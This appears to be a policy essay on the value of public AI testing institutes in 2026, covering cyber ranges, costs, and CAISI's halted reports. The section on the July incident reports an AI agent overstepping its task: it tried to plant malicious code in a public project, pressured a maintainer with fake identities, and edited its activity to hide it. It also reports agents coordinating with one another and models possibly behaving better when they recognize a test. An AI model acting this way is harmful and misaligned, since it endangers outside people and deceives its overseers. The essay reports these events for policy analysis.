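AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a built-in attack route of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then built harder ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defenses and no built-in attack route.

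Designing, building and securing Zero Energy took five months, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models then tried to break in:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
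| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore do not show what a criminal could do with the public versions.

The $168 is the estimated price of using the model during a typical successful run. It suggests how cheaply someone with an unrestricted model could attempt a similar attack, but it is almost no guide to what the test cost the government. If every successful run had cost the median for its model, all 23 together would have cost about $6,700. If five people had worked on the range for five months, at £150,000 a year each including pension and taxes, their time would have cost about £310,000 ($417,000), over 60 times as much as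 the runs, not counting SpecterOps' fee.

Zero Energy may not stay useful for long. It can still show whether a newer model is faster or cheaper, but not whether it could break into a better-defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The Last Ones also became less useful quickly, since four publicly released closed models had completed it by July. AISI will have to keep paying for new ranges to measure the best models.

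AISI's other work includes a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science* and a comparison of downloadable models with closed ones. The comparison found that two leading downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months (AISI). Officials can use the gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability in a closed model will appear in a downloadable one, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

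The AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to build and run evaluations. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that grades the results. Other researchers can reuse these parts instead of writing their own, so the benefit could be many times what AISI spent. But AISI's description of the software includes no usage figures. Free alternatives already existed, including OpenAI's Evals from 2023, so even a high number of users would not show how much work Inspect had saved.

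### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models through a cyber challenge a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and followed these instructions.

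Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

AISI's own mistakes contributed. Errors in some prompts made it appear that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The activity began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring did not flag it until July 28. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since begun adding tighter network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

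The incident also led to useful research. In October, AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Researchers who only asked the model for its views would have missed the danger. But AISI had exposed outsiders to a risk they had not agreed to, and had depended on one of them to stop the malicious code.

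### Would someone else have done the work?

Private evaluators also test hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 39% on hard challenges and 63% on easy ones, up from 17% and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber risk at launch, about two weeks before AISI published. The public would have learned that models were getting much better at hacking even without AISI.

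Private testing has uncovered similar misconduct. Anthropic reported four incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

AISI added a check on OpenAI's rating by a body that doesn't sell AI or testing services, using a network that Britain's cyber agency had reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by evaluators they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement given AISI's work, but it would be accurate without public testing. AISI's independence is also limited, because the companies give it access voluntarily.

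Public money probably adds the most where AISI uses knowledge that only a government has, such as what the intelligence agencies know about real attackers. It adds the least when it pays for scores on tests that a private evaluator could run equally well.

### Survival and influence on other spending

A Conservative government founded AISI in 2023. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 shelved much of the computing money its predecessor had promised, but it kept funding AISI, and ministers added to the institute's budget in October 2026. Closing AISI would have been an easy saving if it had been only a gesture by the previous government.

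AISI's influence on other spending is clearest in the Alignment Project, to which companies and charities also contributed. It is less clear that AISI's work led to the £295 million for biosecurity and cyber defense in the October package. The announcement came after AISI's findings on Mythos and the July incident, but ministers had other reasons to worry, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

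AISI may also influence what companies outside the AI industry spend on security. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience. Nobody has yet measured whether they spent more as a result, but if a thousand of them each spent an extra £100,000, the total would exceed AISI's annual budget.

### The end of CAISSI's reports

CAISSI gave the US government its own testing team. Under its original name, it published draft guidance for developers and tested models jointly with the British institute, according to NIST. It later evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026, and Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The center, then called CAISI, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released but still trailed the leading American models.

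The evaluations were fairly cheap. The center had completed more than 40 by May 2026. If its whole budget up to then had gone to evaluations, each would have cost roughly $400,000 to $700,000. The true cost was lower because the budget also paid for guidance and research. The range is wide because the early budget may have covered one year or two. The upper figure also includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center received the loan for use over two years.

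On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November, ABC News still said the center had stopped publishing its research.

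The halt was partial. On July 23, AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In November, the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Neither document was an evaluation of a new American model.

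Members of both parties have questioned the halt. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and to work with the NSA (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole research community. In August, a group of Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it assesses frontier models (MLex, *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity*, 2026).

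Later that month, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department why the administration had blocked the reports and removed two of the center's leaders. He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had directed it to study them in his AI plan. The joint report on Kimi K3 fits that complaint, because it covers only cyber abilities.

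There are reasons for some secrecy, since detailed results could help attackers and classified tests can still inform officials. But nobody outside the government can now check the quality of most of the center's work, or learn from it. The center passes the survival test only in part, because it has kept its budget but lost most of its freedom to publish.

### Did testing change what companies did?

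The best-documented effect is that developers have learned about vulnerabilities in their models. Transformer reported in July that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISSI found. The comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, because some of its testing is classified. A company may list a vulnerability without having fixed it.

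Evidence of stronger safeguards comes mainly from the companies. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than GPT-5.6 Sol. It credits new training methods and cites a program in which people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks so that OpenAI can fix them. That passage names no institute, so AISI may have found many of those jailbreaks or none. AISI says its access lets it support companies' "safety-related decisions", but gives no example alongside the claim.

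After the July incident, Anthropic called for "a broader conversation" about how to test AI agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October the company published its own assessment of the incident, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better because they recognized the test. It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained them differently because of AISI's findings.

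None of these cases shows an institute's result delaying a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it within days. AISI's findings supported the rating OpenAI had given the model. There is no evidence either way on safety budgets, because frontier labs don't publish them.

### Legal power needs little money

Legal power and political pressure caused the largest changes to releases in 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department used a 2018 export control law to require a license for distributing Anthropic's most advanced models, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until July 1. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organizations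 (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

The June order cost the government almost nothing but may have cost Anthropic a great deal. The company's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the order reduced that by only a tenth, Anthropic would have lost about $171 million in revenue over 19 days, more than all the governments in the earlier comparison budgeted for narrow safety work that year.

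CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the order, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. Transformer also argued in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the decision was arbitrary. Officials had apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the outlet is not a neutral judge of how much testing should count.

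Other critics disagree about whether the government is doing too much or too little. Stratfor warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's oversight is hard to trust because of cuts to agencies and its susceptibility to outside interests. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework that followed in August voluntary "in name only".

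The EU AI Office also has powers that are large compared with its budget. Its maximum fine, applied to Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, would be about $1 billion, around 100 times the EU's estimated annual spending on narrow safety work. But companies can challenge a fine in court, so the office needs staff who can prove that a company broke the rules. The June order shows that a government can act without that kind of evidence, though companies then have little idea how to avoid the next order.

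The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have CAISSI license independent auditors and would require frontier labs to use one. The labs would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

### The case that the surge was symbolic

GPT-6.2 Astra is the best example for those who think the surge in public money was symbolic. AISI found that the model could break into a hardened network without human help, at a cost of $168, and OpenAI agreed that the model's cyber abilities were critical. OpenAI had already launched the model when AISI published. Even a finding this serious had no visible effect on the release, so other findings seem unlikely to affect releases either.

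The American government's decisions in 2026 support the same view, that governments spent little to look as though they were acting while companies remained free to do much as they liked. In early June, American officials halted most of their testing center's public reports without needing to cut its budget. When they wanted to stop a model later that month, they relied on export controls and largely ignored the center. A White House request was enough to keep new American models from AISI for weeks. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who set up the American center and now runs an AI company, wrote that the capacity to check AI systems was not growing along with their abilities.

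The inference from the launch is the weakest part of this case, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, while OpenAI released it with safeguards. OpenAI may have had good reason to think those safeguards were enough, and the Zero Energy results cannot show whether it was right.

### The case that it was not

Before 2023, British ministers had no specialist team to tell them what an unreleased model could do. They now have AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff and whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI has found flaws that developers acknowledge in their own documents. It also published an account of its own failures within about a week of the July incident, which a body set up for show would have had good reason to withhold.

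The White House's efforts to delay AISI's tests and restrict CAISI's reports may also be evidence that the institutes' work is useful. Officials rarely go to such trouble over work they think nobody will use, although they may have just wanted to avoid embarrassment.

A testing team may also become more valuable later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that policy can stay the same for a while and then change suddenly after something frightening happens. A government can issue an emergency order in a day, but it takes years to recruit specialists and build tests like Zero Energy. The June order suggests what happens when a government acts without relying on such a team. Still, this argument justifies the spending only if governments eventually listen to their testing teams.

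Much of the dispute is about what the institutes are for. If AISI's main job is to inform the government, it has done well, but there is much less evidence that it has made companies act more safely. AISI could provide such evidence by publishing, for each model it tests, the date it reported each flaw, what the developer changed, and whether the flaw remained when AISI tested again.
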